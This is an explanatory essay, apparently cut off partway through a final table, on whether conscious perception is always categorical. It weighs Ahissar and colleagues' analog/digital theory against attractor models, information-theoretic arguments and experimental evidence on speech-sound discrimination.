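# Is conscious perception always categorical?

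## The claim and the terms it uses

Psychologists call perception categorical when people perceive a continuous range as a few kinds, with an abrupt change at each boundary, and discriminate better across boundaries than within a kind. In a rainbow, for example, the wavelength of the light changes smoothly from one edge to the other, yet people see a handful of coloured bands. Similarly, when a synthesiser turns the syllable /da/ into /ta/ in small equal steps, listeners hear /da/ for several steps and then, rather suddenly, /ta/.

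Researchers disagree about how far categorical perception extends. In *Mapping the Mind-Brain Duality to a Digital-Analog Perceptual Duality* (2024), the neuroscientists Ehud Ahissar and Merav Ahissar and the computer scientist Daniel Polani argue that it extends to everything we consciously perceive: "conscious (reportable) perception is invariably categorical". The paper is mainly about the relation of mind to brain, but this claim can be considered separately. They intend it to hold for single dimensions, such as the pitch of a tone, as well as for whole objects, such as a car. On their account, the eye, ear and skin use continuous signals, which the brain gradually turns into categories through a chain of neural loops. The process finishes only when a person reports what he or she perceives, "even to oneself".

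People who think conscious perception is always categorical reject an older view that treats colours and phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) as exceptions. On the older view, we perceive pitch, loudness and most other physical dimensions along a continuum, and sort things into kinds mostly in thought. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, a paper on colour vision in infants, quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who said he could discriminate hundreds of colours by sense but had a few dozen categories at best for thinking about them. Another philosopher, Richard Kimberly Heck, went further and denied that anything, strictly speaking, ever looks blue. Heck saw nothing common to the experience of a clear blue sky and the experience of the deep blue sea. Pitch is the usual example of continuous perception, which is why Ahissar and colleagues use it to illustrate categorical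 perception.

### The two marks of categorical perception

The psychologist Alvin Liberman and his co-workers first defined categorical perception in 1957, for phonemes. Ahissar and colleagues work with two characteristics of it. First, as the stimulus changes evenly, the quality we perceive changes abruptly at some point, called the category boundary. Second, given the same physical distance between two stimuli, people tell them apart more easily when a boundary lies between them.

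Suppose eight syllables run from a clear /da/ to a clear /ta/ in equal steps, and listeners switch labels between the fourth and the fifth. Syllables 2 and 4 are as far apart physically as syllables 4 and 6. If the ear responds evenly along the series and categories play no part, listeners should tell the syllables in each pair apart about equally often. If they hear the series categorically, they should do better with 4 and 6.

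Discrimination is stronger evidence than labelling, because a change of label is easy to produce. People asked to sort strangers into "tall" and "short" will draw a boundary somewhere, but nobody supposes that height looks different in kind on either side of it. Better discrimination at the boundary is harder to attribute to a habit of naming, although a listener who has silently named both sounds may compare the names and pay little attention to the sounds.

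### Analog and digital

Ahissar and colleagues state their thesis in engineering terms. An analog signal can take any value within a range, while a digital signal can take only certain separate values, which are fixed in advance and stay stable for a set time. Their model is the transistor. Engineers agree to treat any voltage between, say, 0 and 2 volts as "0" and any voltage between 3 and 5 volts as "1", and they design circuits to avoid the voltages in between. The voltage itself is continuous, like any other physical quantity, and is digital only by convention. Because the same is true of neurons, Ahissar and colleagues reserve "digital" in the full sense for what they call ideas, the items of meaning that one person conveys to another in words. In the abstract of a later talk, *Mind-body dualism*, Ahissar (2026) reduces the contrast to whether a signal is continuous or discrete "in time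 and value".

Philosophers have used "analog" in other ways too. Jacob Beck found dozens of competing accounts and sorted them into three groups in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception* (2023). On the continuous conception, a representation is analog if there is always a third possible value between any two. On the mirroring conception, it is analog if it preserves the structure of what it represents, for instance because its magnitude rises and falls with the magnitude it stands for, as the height of a mercury column does with temperature. On the practical conception, it is analog if nobody can reliably read it or copy it exactly. If you mark a friend's height on a rope, for example, you may get it right to the nearest millimetre, but there is a limit to how precise you can be.

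A representation can be analog in the sense of mirroring what it represents without being continuous. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a clock whose hands advance in jumps. The hour hand can occupy only a limited number of positions, so the clock is discrete, yet the angle of the hand still mirrors the time of day. The mirroring sense is the useful one for perception. In this sense, the magnitude of an analog representation varies with the magnitude it represents, and the representation is often, but not always, continuous.

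Suppose that hearing worked like the stepping clock, with several hundred positions running in order from low pitch to high. Conscious pitch would then be discrete, much as Ahissar and colleagues claim, but it would also be an analog representation of frequency. An experiment could therefore show that people's percepts keep the order and spacing of the stimuli without showing that those percepts are continuous. Evidence that percepts change in steps would also leave open whether those steps represent magnitude.

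The two sides disagree only if conscious categories are coarser than the differences people can detect. Pointing out that every sense has limited resolution therefore doesn't help much, since a defender of the traditional view can accept that people distinguish only a finite number of pitches. The "just-noticeable difference" between two stimuli isn't a fixed step size either because, as Beck notes, it depends on a criterion the experimenter picks, such as success on 75 per cent of trials. A lower percentage gives a smaller difference.

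### Two senses of "conscious", and two ways to carry a category

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious when it is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like to the person having it, whether or not they can report it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. When a driver brakes at a red light and can say why, she has access to the colour, and the way the red looks to her is phenomenal.

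Ahissar and colleagues pair access consciousness with the digital and phenomenal consciousness with the analog. Explaining the pairing in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 237 Ehud Ahissar* (2026), Ehud Ahissar counts everything that happens in his brain and body as subjective experience, but says he can talk only about the states that carry a label. He can say that he calls a shade green because it is closer to green than to blue, but he cannot describe the processes that led to the label or what seeing green is like for him. The Transmitter's short notice of the interview, *Ehud Ahissar offers a new kind of dualism for neuroscience*, describes the theory in the same terms: people communicate digitally, even with themselves, and experience the world through an analog process.

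That sounds like a theory on which much experience is not categorical. But the 2024 paper puts "reportable" in brackets after "conscious", as if the two words meant the same, and rejects any attempt to separate an "external" report from an "internal" percept. It treats perceiving and reporting as one continuous process. Its argument from facts about reports to a conclusion about perception relies heavily on this premise. Anyone who thinks that a person can see more than she says will want separate evidence for the conclusion.

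It is also ambiguous what it means for a percept to include a category, because the percept could represent the category explicitly or only implicitly. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* illustrates the difference by comparing the sentence "the spotted leopard is lying in the green grass" with a photograph of the same scene. The word "green" represents the category explicitly, because it stands for greenness and nothing more specific, and it can be reused unchanged in a sentence about a green tree. The photograph also carries the information that the grass is green, but only implicitly, because arguably no part of it shows the green without also showing the exact shade.

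Every exact shade of green is a shade of green, so even a purely photographic kind of vision, which registered only exact shades, would categorize implicitly. If implicit categories were enough, the thesis would be trivially true, so it has content only if it is about explicit categories. There is a separate dispute about whether an explicit category in perception must also be a concept of the kind that people use in reasoning. Block, for one, thinks that it need not be.

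### Three readings of the thesis

"Invariably categorical" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The report claim is that what people say about what they perceive comes in categories. If "say" means "say in words", this is close to true by definition, since a vocabulary is finite and a word such as "green" covers many shades. Ahissar and colleagues do tie communication between brains to explicit language, and set aside gestures and intonation. The claim becomes testable when people can answer in some other way, such as moving a slider or adjusting one light until it matches another. Answers that followed the stimulus smoothly, without bunching around a few values, would count against it. Ahissar and colleagues already accept a result of roughly this kind. When people rate speech sounds on a continuous scale, their answers lie closer to the sensory detail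 than to the linguistic categories, although their verbal reports are categorical. Ahissar and colleagues even recommend analog reports for measuring how finely a person or an animal categorises, because training in digital answers may create categories that weren't there before. So the report claim probably holds only for verbal reports.

The added-category claim is that every conscious percept includes a category, whatever finer detail it also includes. A single clear exception would refute it. Someone would have to perceive a colour or a tone consciously, well enough to pick out its match from a set, yet show no sign of having categorized it, with no category boundary along the range and no better discrimination across one. Researchers could look for exceptions in infants, people who have lost the names of colours, and adults who glimpse something too briefly to tell what it is. A defender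 can always reply that the person at least saw "something", or "a light", but counting categories that broad would make the claim empty. A fair test therefore has to specify beforehand which categories count.

The category-only claim is that nothing finer than a category is conscious. This is the strongest and most surprising reading, but an ordinary experience would count against it, such as seeing a difference between two reds that one calls by the same name. The person would have to notice the difference. A correct guess in a forced choice would not be enough, because unconscious processing might produce it. Most people who have tried to match paint to a wall would say they have noticed such differences.

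The defender can also reply here that the person has switched to finer categories, such as scarlet and crimson, or "lighter" and "darker", so what looked like detail within a category was a second set of categories. This reply has some merit, since people do learn finer distinctions with practice. But if the defender gives it for every difference that anyone can detect, there will be as many categories as detectable differences, and the traditional view will no longer rule anything out.

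Evidence for a weaker reading of the claim is not necessarily evidence for a stronger one. The fact that people name colours with a dozen words is not evidence that they see only a dozen colours. Even if every percept includes a category, it may also include any amount of detail.

The 2024 paper contains support for both of the stronger readings. Among their assumptions, Ahissar and colleagues write that we are explicitly conscious "only of the digital ideas", which is almost word for word the category-only claim. But when they define categorical perception, they say that we perceive members of one category as more similar to one another, though not all as equal, and assign them to the same group by default. In discussing pitch, they write that listeners "consciously perceive" a tone as more similar to earlier tones of its category, which makes sense only if conscious pitch can shift by degrees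 inside a category. Elsewhere they write that the perceiver experiences both digital and analog references to a thing in each episode of perception. The other three passages fit the added-category claim much better.

The passages can be reconciled by taking "explicitly conscious" to mean access-conscious. The category-only claim would then apply to access, and the finer detail would belong to phenomenal consciousness, where nobody can report it. The authors may intend this, but people do seem able to report some of the finer detail. A person who sees that two reds differ can usually say so, point to the brighter one, and choose between them on that basis. The difference is then access-conscious by Block's definition, even though both reds fall under one name.

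## The theoretical argument for discrete conscious reports

Ahissar and colleagues base their claim about perception on a claim about communication. They argue that a human brain interacts with its surroundings in exactly two ways. In what they call the brain-world domain, it exchanges physical signals with things through the senses and muscles. For example, the eye moves, the light on the retina changes, neurons respond and the eye moves again, all without a central clock or a fixed set of permitted values. In what they call the brain-brain domain, it exchanges meanings with other brains through language, using discrete words. The sound waves that carry the words are continuous, so only the meaning belongs to the brain-brain domain.

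In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Brains deal with the physical world through continuous signals.
2. Brains convey meanings to one another through discrete symbols, because discrete symbols survive noise much better than continuous signals do.
3. A person who reports what she perceives, even silently to herself, uses the same discrete symbols.
4. Conscious perception is perception that a person can report.
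5. So conscious perception always comes in categories.

Few neuroscientists would dispute the first step. The fourth equates "conscious" with "reportable", which is disputed. The third is less obvious than it looks, because it isn't clear why a person would need a noise-proof code to tell herself something. When the host of Brain Inspired asked Ahissar about thinking alone in a room, he answered that this is still brain-brain activity, because you talk to yourself using the same capacity you would use to talk to someone else. That is plausible for inner speech, but less so for noticing that the bathwater is getting warmer.

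In the same interview, Ahissar says that a person can squeeze through a narrow opening without any digital step, because the lower loops adjust the movement as it goes along. The person needs the digital step to tell somebody that the opening is too narrow. But they presumably see the opening while squeezing through it. If so, they are either silently reporting it to themselves the whole time or conscious of something they have not yet put into the second channel.

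### Why noise favours separate symbols

Ahissar and colleagues use a coin to explain the advantage of discrete symbols. Suppose you want to tell a friend that a coin is 3 cm across. If you hold two fingers 3 cm apart, she cannot separate the distance you meant from the wobble in your hand and her own error in judging the gap. If you instead agree that each raised finger stands for a centimetre and hold up three, she will almost certainly get it right, because you have also agreed never to signal a value between two and three.

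For example, suppose the sender can signal any length from 0 to 10 cm, and noise adds a random error with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The two people agree on ten levels, 1 cm apart, at 0.5 cm, 1.5 cm and so on, and the receiver picks the level nearest to what she sees. She misreads an inner level whenever the error exceeds 0.5 cm (one standard deviation) in either direction, which happens about 32 per cent of the time. If they agree on only two levels, at 2.5 and 7.5 cm, she misreads one only when the error exceeds 2.5 cm (five standard deviations) towards the other level, which happens about three times in ten million.

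The table adds two intermediate cases. Its last column gives how much information gets through per signal, in bits, if the sender uses all levels equally often. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

| Levels | Gap between levels | Chance of misreading a level (an inner one, if there are any) | Information that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 cm | 32% | 2.2 bits |
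| 5 | 2 cm | 4.6% | 2.1 bits |
| 4 | 2.5 cm | 1.2% | 1.9 bits |
| 2 | 5 cm | 0.00003% | 1.0 bit |

Ten levels convey the most information even though the receiver gets nearly a third of the signals wrong, because her mistakes almost always land on the neighbouring level. Noise is therefore a reason to use few categories only when errors have serious consequences or the receiver can't do the work of resolving them. In an appendix, Ahissar and colleagues add the assumption that finer resolution needs a more complex receiver, and that complexity takes a lot of resources. They suggest that biological systems therefore give up some performance to keep decoding simple. As the receiver tolerates less ambiguity, the sender has to replace many finely graded signals with a few well-separated ones.

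The argument gets stronger when messages pass from person to person. If sixteen people in a row copy a length, each with the same typical error, the standard deviation grows to 2 cm and the original length is mostly lost. With only two levels, each person restores the signal to its proper value before passing it on, and the chance of a mistake anywhere in the chain is about five in a million. A related argument is that a digital item can be stored, copied in full and resumed from later, unlike a process that never stops changing.

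The example also supports the idea that labels are coarser than perception. A receiver who sees two of these noisy lengths, half a centimetre apart, can correctly say which was longer about three times in four, but levels that close together would not work as reliable labels. So a report limited to one quick, dependable symbol will leave out differences that the person can detect.

But a report may consist of several symbols. Seven two-level signals in a row can distinguish 128 lengths, less than a millimetre apart, and the receiver will misread one of the seven only about twice in a million messages. Averaging seven analog signals would still leave an error of almost 2 mm. Number words and phrases like "slightly greener than the other one" work in much the same way. A speaker who is willing to use more symbols can therefore make a discrete report as precise as they like. The reliability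 argument supports the report claim, that people talk in separate symbols and that a single short word covers a range, but it doesn't show that the person experienced only the range.

### From the sense organ to a stable state

Ahissar and colleagues propose a chain of three conversions to explain how continuous signals could become symbols. They present it as one of many possible arrangements.

The chain starts in the sense organ, where pressure on the skin or light on the retina changes the voltage of a receptor cell smoothly, roughly in step with the stimulus. The sense organ then converts this voltage into spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send over long distances. Spikes carry information mostly in their timing. They can occur at any moment, so the signal is not yet categorical, even though a neuron's spikes look digital because they are all about the same size.

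Loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, then convert spike times into firing rates. The paper's main example is the phase-locked loop, a circuit that engineers use to track a rhythm. Some cortical neurons fire rhythmically on their own, and their rhythm serves as a prediction of when the next input should arrive. Neurons in the thalamus compare this prediction with the actual arrival, and the mismatch determines how many spikes a population of neurons fires. The paper cites evidence for such circuits in touch and vision.

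They describe the resulting signal as neither analog nor digital. A finite number of neurons can fire only a finite number of spikes in a given window, so the total can take only certain values, but it varies randomly among them. The steps between values can be very small, though. If a thousand neurons each fire between 0 and 20 spikes, the total can take 20,001 different values, far more than are needed to represent the pitch of a tone.

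The coarse categories come from the last conversion. It happens in recurrent cortical networks, whose neurons feed back on one another. Such a network can settle into one of a few patterns of activity and stay there for tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Ahissar and colleagues call this a "digital-rate" signal and cite recordings in which activity in some cortical areas becomes roughly stationary when a subject reports perceiving something. The network must have at least two stable patterns with a barrier between them, and it acquires these patterns by learning.

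Each conversion also runs in reverse, so that an expected word or object changes what the lower stages are ready for. This part of the scheme builds on reverse hierarchy theory, which Merav Ahissar helped develop and according to which conscious vision starts with general content. The evidence for the downward direction is uneven. In the Brain Inspired interview, Ehud Ahissar suggests that expectations about the next word reach down to the hair cells of the inner ear, but adds that many hearing experts object to this.

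### How an attractor makes a category

An attractor is a state towards which a network's activity settles from many different starting points. The simplest equation with two of them is

dx/dt = x − x³

where x is the activity of the network, measured from the midpoint between its low and high states, and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The rate is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1, x is larger than x³, so the activity rises; above 1 it falls. Any starting point above 0 therefore leads to 1, and any starting point below 0 leads to −1. At 0 itself the activity stays put only until something nudges it.

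A network that starts at 0.1 and one that starts at 0.9 both end at 1. The first takes about 4.2 units of time to come within 1 per cent of that value, and the second takes about 1.2. Once both have settled, nobody can tell from the final value where the activity began or what path it took. The argument for discrete reports depends on this loss of information.

The equation also produces both features of categorical perception. Starting values of −0.1 and 0.1 are only 0.2 apart but end as far apart as possible, which creates an abrupt boundary at 0. Starting values of 0.3 and 0.5 are also 0.2 apart, but they end at the same value. If discrimination depended only on the end states, people would easily distinguish the first pair and be unable to distinguish the second.

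Real listeners and viewers do better than that within a category, and the equation may explain why. After five units of time, the two networks that began at 0.1 and 0.9 still differ by about 0.002. Neurons are noisy enough to hide this difference, so it is reasonable to say that the information is gone in practice. But the time a network needs to settle depends on where it started, and another circuit could register that time. A shade of green near the border with blue would then get the same label as a clear green, but the judgment would feel slow or uncertain. Ahissar and colleagues themselves suggest that their loops yield a measure of confidence, based on how well predicted and actual signals match.

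A stimulus usually lasts longer than an instant. If it keeps driving the network, the equation becomes dx/dt = x − x³ + I, where I is the strength of the input. With I at 0.1, the upper resting point moves to about 1.05, and with I at 0.2, to about 1.09. The network is still clearly in its high state, but its exact level depends on the stimulus. Differences inside the category shrink without disappearing, which is very close to the paper's account of perceived similarity. This model fits the added-category claim well, but it doesn't fit the category-only claim unless something else prevents the small differences from becoming conscious.

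### The loss of the path and the "explanatory gap"

The argument uses attractors for a second, more ambitious purpose. Philosophers speak of an explanatory gap between a physical account of the brain and what it is like to see red or feel pain. David Chalmers called the task of bridging this gap the hard problem of consciousness, and later added the "meta-problem" of explaining why people think there is a hard problem.

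Ahissar and colleagues address the meta-problem, the question of why consciousness seems impossible to explain physically, by arguing that people cannot trace their ideas back to the brain processes that produced them. When someone reports seeing a car, the processes in her brain have converged on attractors that go with the report "seeing a car", and a vast number of different processes could have converged there. On their account, the mental realm consists of the ideas that people can communicate, so it contains the end state but not the process that led to it. From the inside, she cannot get back from the idea to the physical events behind it, and she mistakes this limit for a gap in nature. Scientists who study her brain from outside can in principle explain how those events led to the idea. Ahissar and colleagues therefore distinguish philosophical reducibility, which they think is possible,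 from practical reducibility within a single brain, which they think is impossible.

This explains why people cannot say how they arrived at "green", but it is less clear that it explains the puzzle about what green is like. Plenty of processes discard their history without seeming mysterious. A calculator displaying 12 doesn't show whether someone typed 3 × 4 or 6 + 6, and most of us know the capital of France without remembering how we learned it. Something more than a missing history must make colour and pain seem mysterious.

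The argument has testable consequences. If the lost path is the source of the puzzle, recognising a friend should seem as hard to explain as seeing red, since both end in a category, and anything people do without categories, such as mimicry or analog gestures, should produce no explanatory gap.

Bodily feelings would be a good test of the second prediction. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* links feeling to signals from the internal organs, many of which travel along nerve fibres with no insulating myelin. Signalling in these fibres is slow and continuous, and responds by degrees to the chemicals around them. If nausea arises from such signalling, it depends relatively little on digital conversion, yet it seems as hard to explain as the experience of red. The argument's authors could reply that people do categorise nausea, because they have a word for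 it, and their paper explicitly leaves emotions aside. But the feeling of nausea seems more puzzling than the fact that people have a word for it.

### Do stable states have to be categories?

A recurrent network can have a continuous range of resting states rather than a small number of attractors. These states form a line in a line attractor and a closed circle in a ring attractor. For example, in a network with two quantities, x and y, where dy/dt = −y and dx/dt = 0, y decays to zero from any starting value, while x stays where it started, whether that is 0.1 or 0.9. The activity converges and the initial value of y is lost, but the graded value of x is preserved.

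Feedback and stability do not by themselves make a brain's states discrete. Neuroscientists use ring attractors to model head-direction cells, which track the direction an animal is facing, and line attractors to model how the brain holds the eyes steady at any of many angles. In both models, the stable states form a continuum. Whether a network has discrete states depends on how its connections are arranged, and Ahissar and colleagues assume an arrangement with a finite number of states when they write that the network learns those states.

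They have a reasonable defence, which is that continuous attractors are fragile. Nothing pushes x back to its old value after a disturbance, so noise makes it drift, and a slight flaw in the connections can break the row into a few separate resting points. A discrete attractor corrects small errors. They rely on this to classify kinds of memory. Working memory and the memory of facts and events seem digital to them, while motor skills and iconic memory, the very brief store of visual detail, seem analog. The case for categories is therefore stronger for a tone someone has to remember for several seconds than for one she is listening to now. Their experimental examples, on comparing tones and vibrations, mostly involve memory.

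A representation can also be categorical without being discrete. *The discrete perception of continuous speech*, a preprint, separates two questions that researchers often conflate: whether a representation is about a sensory cue or a category, and whether it is continuous or discrete. A listener's brain might represent how strongly a sound belongs to /d/ on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be a continuous representation of a category. A discrete representation of a cue would work like a clock whose hand moves in steps. Finding that a percept includes a category therefore doesn't show that the underlying representation is discrete.

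Gualtiero Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, reaches a similar conclusion about thinking. Jerry Fodor and others had proposed that people think in an inner language that works like the code of a digital computer. Piccinini argues that the evidence about neurons rules this out. He thinks some neural representations do mirror the structure of language, with parts that act as subjects and predicates, but that they encode information nondigitally. If he is right, a brain state can function like the word "green" without being one of a fixed set of digits.

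Ahissar and colleagues would accept some of this. They call cortical attractors only "near-digital" because they reserve "digital" in the full sense for ideas. But if the brain's states only approximate digital ones, and how closely depends on the network and the task, then only the conventions of communication can justify the word "invariably" in the thesis.

### Predictions and the 2026 restatement

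Ahissar and colleagues think that the need to communicate drives perceptual categorization, so they predict that species and societies with richer social exchange will have richer perceptual categories. They also predict that, other things being equal, a group that needs more reliable communication will keep fewer categories, as in the example with the noisy lengths.

The warning that training subjects to give digital answers may create categories applies to animals too. The example is a 1978 experiment in which Patricia Kuhl and James Miller trained chinchillas on speech sounds. An animal could instead give an analog report, such as how fast it runs or how long it holds down a lever.

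These predictions test where categories come from, so they would not settle whether conscious perception is always categorical. Finding many sharp categories in a solitary species would count against the social explanation, but perception could still always be categorical. Even if social life and categories were perfectly correlated, a great deal of experience could be uncategorized. The prediction that psychedelic drugs destabilise attractors across large areas of cortex during hallucinations comes closer to testing the claim about perception. If they do, and people can still describe what they saw in some detail, then conscious perception depends less on stable attractors than the theory implies.

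In 2024, the authors placed neural networks mainly in the brain-brain domain because those networks took in digital frames and produced digital outputs, usually without an animal's sensory loops. They also predicted that an artificial agent with both analog and digital perception, and with attractors between the two, might report having perceptions that it could not communicate.

Ahissar restated the theory in May 2026 on Brain Inspired, whose host said that the paper had appeared in *Psychological Review*. He stressed that everything he said was a hypothesis. In his summary for the show notes, he wrote that "the mind, and consciousness, emerge as social-like phenomena". He also extended the social prediction to every animal that lives in a society, which he said must have some digital form of communication, even if only "friend" and "enemy" or "food" and "no food".

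He was more explicit than the paper about how experience relates to categories. When asked, he agreed and said that "all experience is analog and all thoughts are digital". Taken literally, this contradicts the category-only claim if that claim is about experience. It limits categories to thought and report, which is fairly close to the traditional view that the 2024 paper was meant to replace.

Two of Ahissar's examples also suggest that conscious perception may not always be categorical. He said the word "chair" in Hebrew to the host, who does not speak it, and remarked that the host had received the signal without categorising it. The host had evidently heard something, so a defender of the categorical view would have to say that he put it under a broader heading such as "foreign word" or "noise". Ahissar also described friends who practise perceiving a tree without the word "tree". He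 said that the word comes back very quickly, but that one friend felt something during the exercise that he had never felt before and still remembers.

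## Labelling and discrimination of speech sounds

The classic evidence for categorical perception comes from consonants. In *The Discrimination of Speech Sounds Within and Across Phoneme Boundaries*, Liberman and colleagues (1957) tested whether listeners discriminate sounds better across phoneme boundaries than within categories. They expected this, partly because people learning a new language often struggle to hear distinctions that their own language doesn't use.

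They synthesised fourteen syllables that ran from /b/ through /d/ to /g/. The syllables differed only in the starting frequency of one band of resonance, which rose by the same amount at each step. In the labelling task, listeners heard the syllables one at a time in random order and called each one /b/, /d/ or /g/. In the ABX task, they heard two different syllables, A and B, followed by a third, X, and said which of the two X matched. Listeners could in principle do this without naming the sounds, so the ABX task seemed to measure what they heard independently of how they labelled it.

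### Predicting discrimination from labels

Suppose that listeners hear nothing but the category. In the ABX task, a listener would then silently label all three sounds and choose whichever of A and B has the same label as X. If she has given A and B the same label, she has to guess. With only two labels in play, her chance of a correct answer is

P = ½[1 + (pA − pB)²]

where pA is the chance that she gives sound A a certain label, such as /b/, and pB is the chance that she gives sound B that label. Both numbers come from the labelling task, so the experimenter has nothing left to adjust to improve the fit.

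For example, suppose two sounds lie on either side of a boundary, listeners call A /b/ 90 per cent of the time and B /b/ 10 per cent of the time, and X is the same as A. On 81 per cent of trials, the listener labels A as /b/ and B as /d/. She then answers correctly if she also calls X /b/, which she does nine times in ten. On 18 per cent of trials, she gives A and B the same label and guesses. On the last 1 per cent, she labels A as /d/ and B as /b/, and answers correctly only if she calls X /d/, which she does one time in ten. The total is 0.729 + 0.09 + 0.001, or 82 per cent correct.

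If two sounds are both usually labelled /b/, at rates of 95 and 85 per cent, the difference is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the listener should be right 50.5 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Squaring the difference keeps the predicted scores low even near a boundary. If listeners call one sound /b/ 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, the formula predicts only 58 per cent correct.

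The formula roughly predicted the pattern of results. Discrimination was best around the phoneme boundaries and worst in the middle of the categories, but listeners scored somewhat higher than they would have using labels alone. Later experiments repeatedly found the same excess. According to *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* (Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues, 2022), few studies have found true chance performance within a category.

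The formula is roughly a numerical version of the category-only claim, so the excess is evidence against that claim. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because the formula assumes that people label a sound the same way whether they hear it alone or right after another one. A listener who has just heard a very clear /b/ may be more likely to call the next syllable /d/, which would raise her score even if she perceived only the categories. Researchers needed other tasks to rule this out.

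### Memory and the third sound

In the ABX task, the listener has to remember A and B until she hears X. The sounds are typically about a second apart. She quickly forgets exactly how a syllable sounded but still remembers that it was a /b/. By the time she hears X, she may have little left to compare except the labels, even if she heard the difference between A and B clearly a second or two earlier.

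Apfelbaum and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which Ellen Gerrits, Bert Schouten and their co-workers tested the same sounds in several discrimination tasks. The results looked less categorical in tasks that required listeners to remember less. In the task with the lightest memory load, listeners discriminated well, and their accuracy was unrelated to the category boundary. Longer pauses between the sounds made performance more categorical.

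They also found that listeners in the ABX task are strongly biased towards saying that X matches B, the more recent sound. A listener who always gave this answer would score exactly 50 per cent, however good her hearing was. So a near-chance score on sounds from the same category may reflect this bias as well as a failure to hear the difference.

*Grouping in object recognition*, a paper mainly about how people identify letters, describes a similar result for voice onset time, the delay between the release of the lips or tongue and the start of vocal cord vibration. This delay is the main difference between /b/ and /p/. Listeners can detect a far smaller difference in voice onset time than in the ABX task if they hear one sound per trial and only have to say which of two it was, with the same two sounds used for a whole block of trials. The smallest difference they can detect shows no relation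 to the boundaries between speech sounds in their language.

A listener who notices that one /b/ is breathier than another has consciously perceived a difference within the category /b/, even if it doesn't help her understand anybody. A defender of the categorical view might say that repeating one pair of sounds teaches people to notice a click or a breathiness that they would ignore in ordinary speech. That may well be true, but people who have learned to notice such a difference still perceive it consciously.

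Memory therefore explains a good deal of the classic result, but probably not all of it. Beach, Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*, note that categorical discrimination appears more reliably for consonants than for vowels, although both need remembering. Their own brain recordings contained both the category and finer detail. Vowels probably show the effect less reliably because they last longer and leave a stronger auditory memory. If so, the difference between consonants and vowels is better evidence of how long the detail stays available than of whether listeners had it in the first place.

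### Detail that affects speed, word recognition and gaze

Researchers can also look for traces of acoustic detail in tasks that require only the category. Pisoni and Tash (1974), in *Reaction times to comparisons within and across phonetic categories*, used seven synthetic syllables from /ba/ to /pa/, with voice onset times from 0 to 60 milliseconds in steps of 10. Nine listeners heard the syllables in pairs, a quarter of a second apart. They pressed one key if both syllables were /ba/ or both were /pa/, and another key if one was /ba/ and the other was /pa/.

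Some of the "same" pairs consisted of one syllable played twice. In others, the two syllables had the same label but differed by 20 milliseconds in voice onset time. The listeners nearly always answered "same" correctly for both kinds of pair, but they took 41 milliseconds longer on average when the syllables were acoustically different. If they had been comparing only the categories, they should have been equally fast.

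One syllable in the unlike /ba/ pairs was fairly close to the boundary of about 30 milliseconds, so the delay might have occurred because that syllable was hard to label. Pisoni and Tash checked this by looking at the two categories separately. The delay was 31 milliseconds for /ba/ pairs and 49 for /pa/ pairs, in which neither syllable was hard to label. They concluded that people first compare the sounds themselves, and compare the labels only if the sounds are neither clearly identical nor clearly different. The "different" answers fit this account, since they were slower when the voice onset times were 20 milliseconds apart than when they were 40 or 60 apart.

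The study tested only nine people, all of whom had heard synthetic speech before. A bigger problem here is that the delay doesn't show what the listeners were aware of. They answered "same" for 99 per cent of the unlike pairs, as the instructions required, and nobody asked them whether the syllables had sounded different. Pisoni and Tash mention another experiment that bears more directly on awareness, in which listeners discriminated consonants better after the experimenters told them to attend to small acoustic differences. People who can improve by attending to a difference presumably have some conscious access to it.

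These effects extend to whole words. Hearing "king" makes people quicker to recognise "queen", but Apfelbaum and colleagues report that this effect shrinks when the /k/ in "king" is closer to a /g/. A sceptic could answer that people may have heard "ging" on some trials, which is unrelated to "queen".

Eye-tracking experiments avoid that objection. In one, participants heard a word somewhere between "beach" and "peach" and clicked on the matching picture while a camera recorded where they looked. Bob McMurray, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, and his co-workers analysed only the trials on which people clicked on the picture of the beach, for example. The closer the sound was to the boundary, the more people had glanced at the peach. Mishearing /b/ as /p/ outright can't easily explain this, since anyone who had should have clicked on the peach.

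The eyes are always on one picture or another, so a smooth average might still come from people who switch between two definite interpretations during a trial. Apfelbaum and colleagues think this is implausible and that mouse-tracking studies rule it out. Even if they are right, Ahissar and colleagues can accept the result, because in their theory sensory signals are continuous until quite late and the eyes belong to the loops that deal with the physical world. A person doesn't usually know that her gaze has strayed to the peach. Reaction times, priming and eye movements therefore show that the listener retains the detail, but they don't show whether she consciously hears it.

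### How a forced choice produces a sharp boundary

The labelling task makes the listener choose /b/ or /p/ on every trial, so she cannot report that a sound was somewhere in between. Her answers can therefore show a sharp boundary even if she heard some of the sounds as intermediate.

Suppose a listener hears a sound as 60 per cent like /b/ and 40 per cent like /p/. If she always picks the likelier label, she will call it /b/ every time, just as she would a perfect /b/. This rule for answering will make her labels jump abruptly from all /b/ to all /p/ near the midpoint of the series. If she instead picks /b/ on six trials out of ten, to match the proportions she hears, her labels will change gradually along the series.

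A gradual change is just as ambiguous, because it could come from someone who hears every sound as a clear /b/ or a clear /p/ but whose hearing is noisy. Such a listener might hear a sound near the boundary as the wrong consonant on four trials out of ten. The table compares three imaginary listeners who hear the same ambiguous sound ten times. They answer first by pressing one of two buttons, then by marking a point on a line from /b/ to /p/.

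| What the listener hears | Answers with two buttons | Marks on the line |
|---|---|---|
| A clear /b/ on six trials and a clear /p/ on four | Six /b/, four /p/ | Six at the /b/ end, four at the /p/ end |
| Something in between, and she picks the likelier label | Ten /b/ | All about 60 per cent of the way to /b/ |
| Something in between, and she picks labels in proportion | Six /b/, four /p/ | All about 60 per cent of the way to /b/ |

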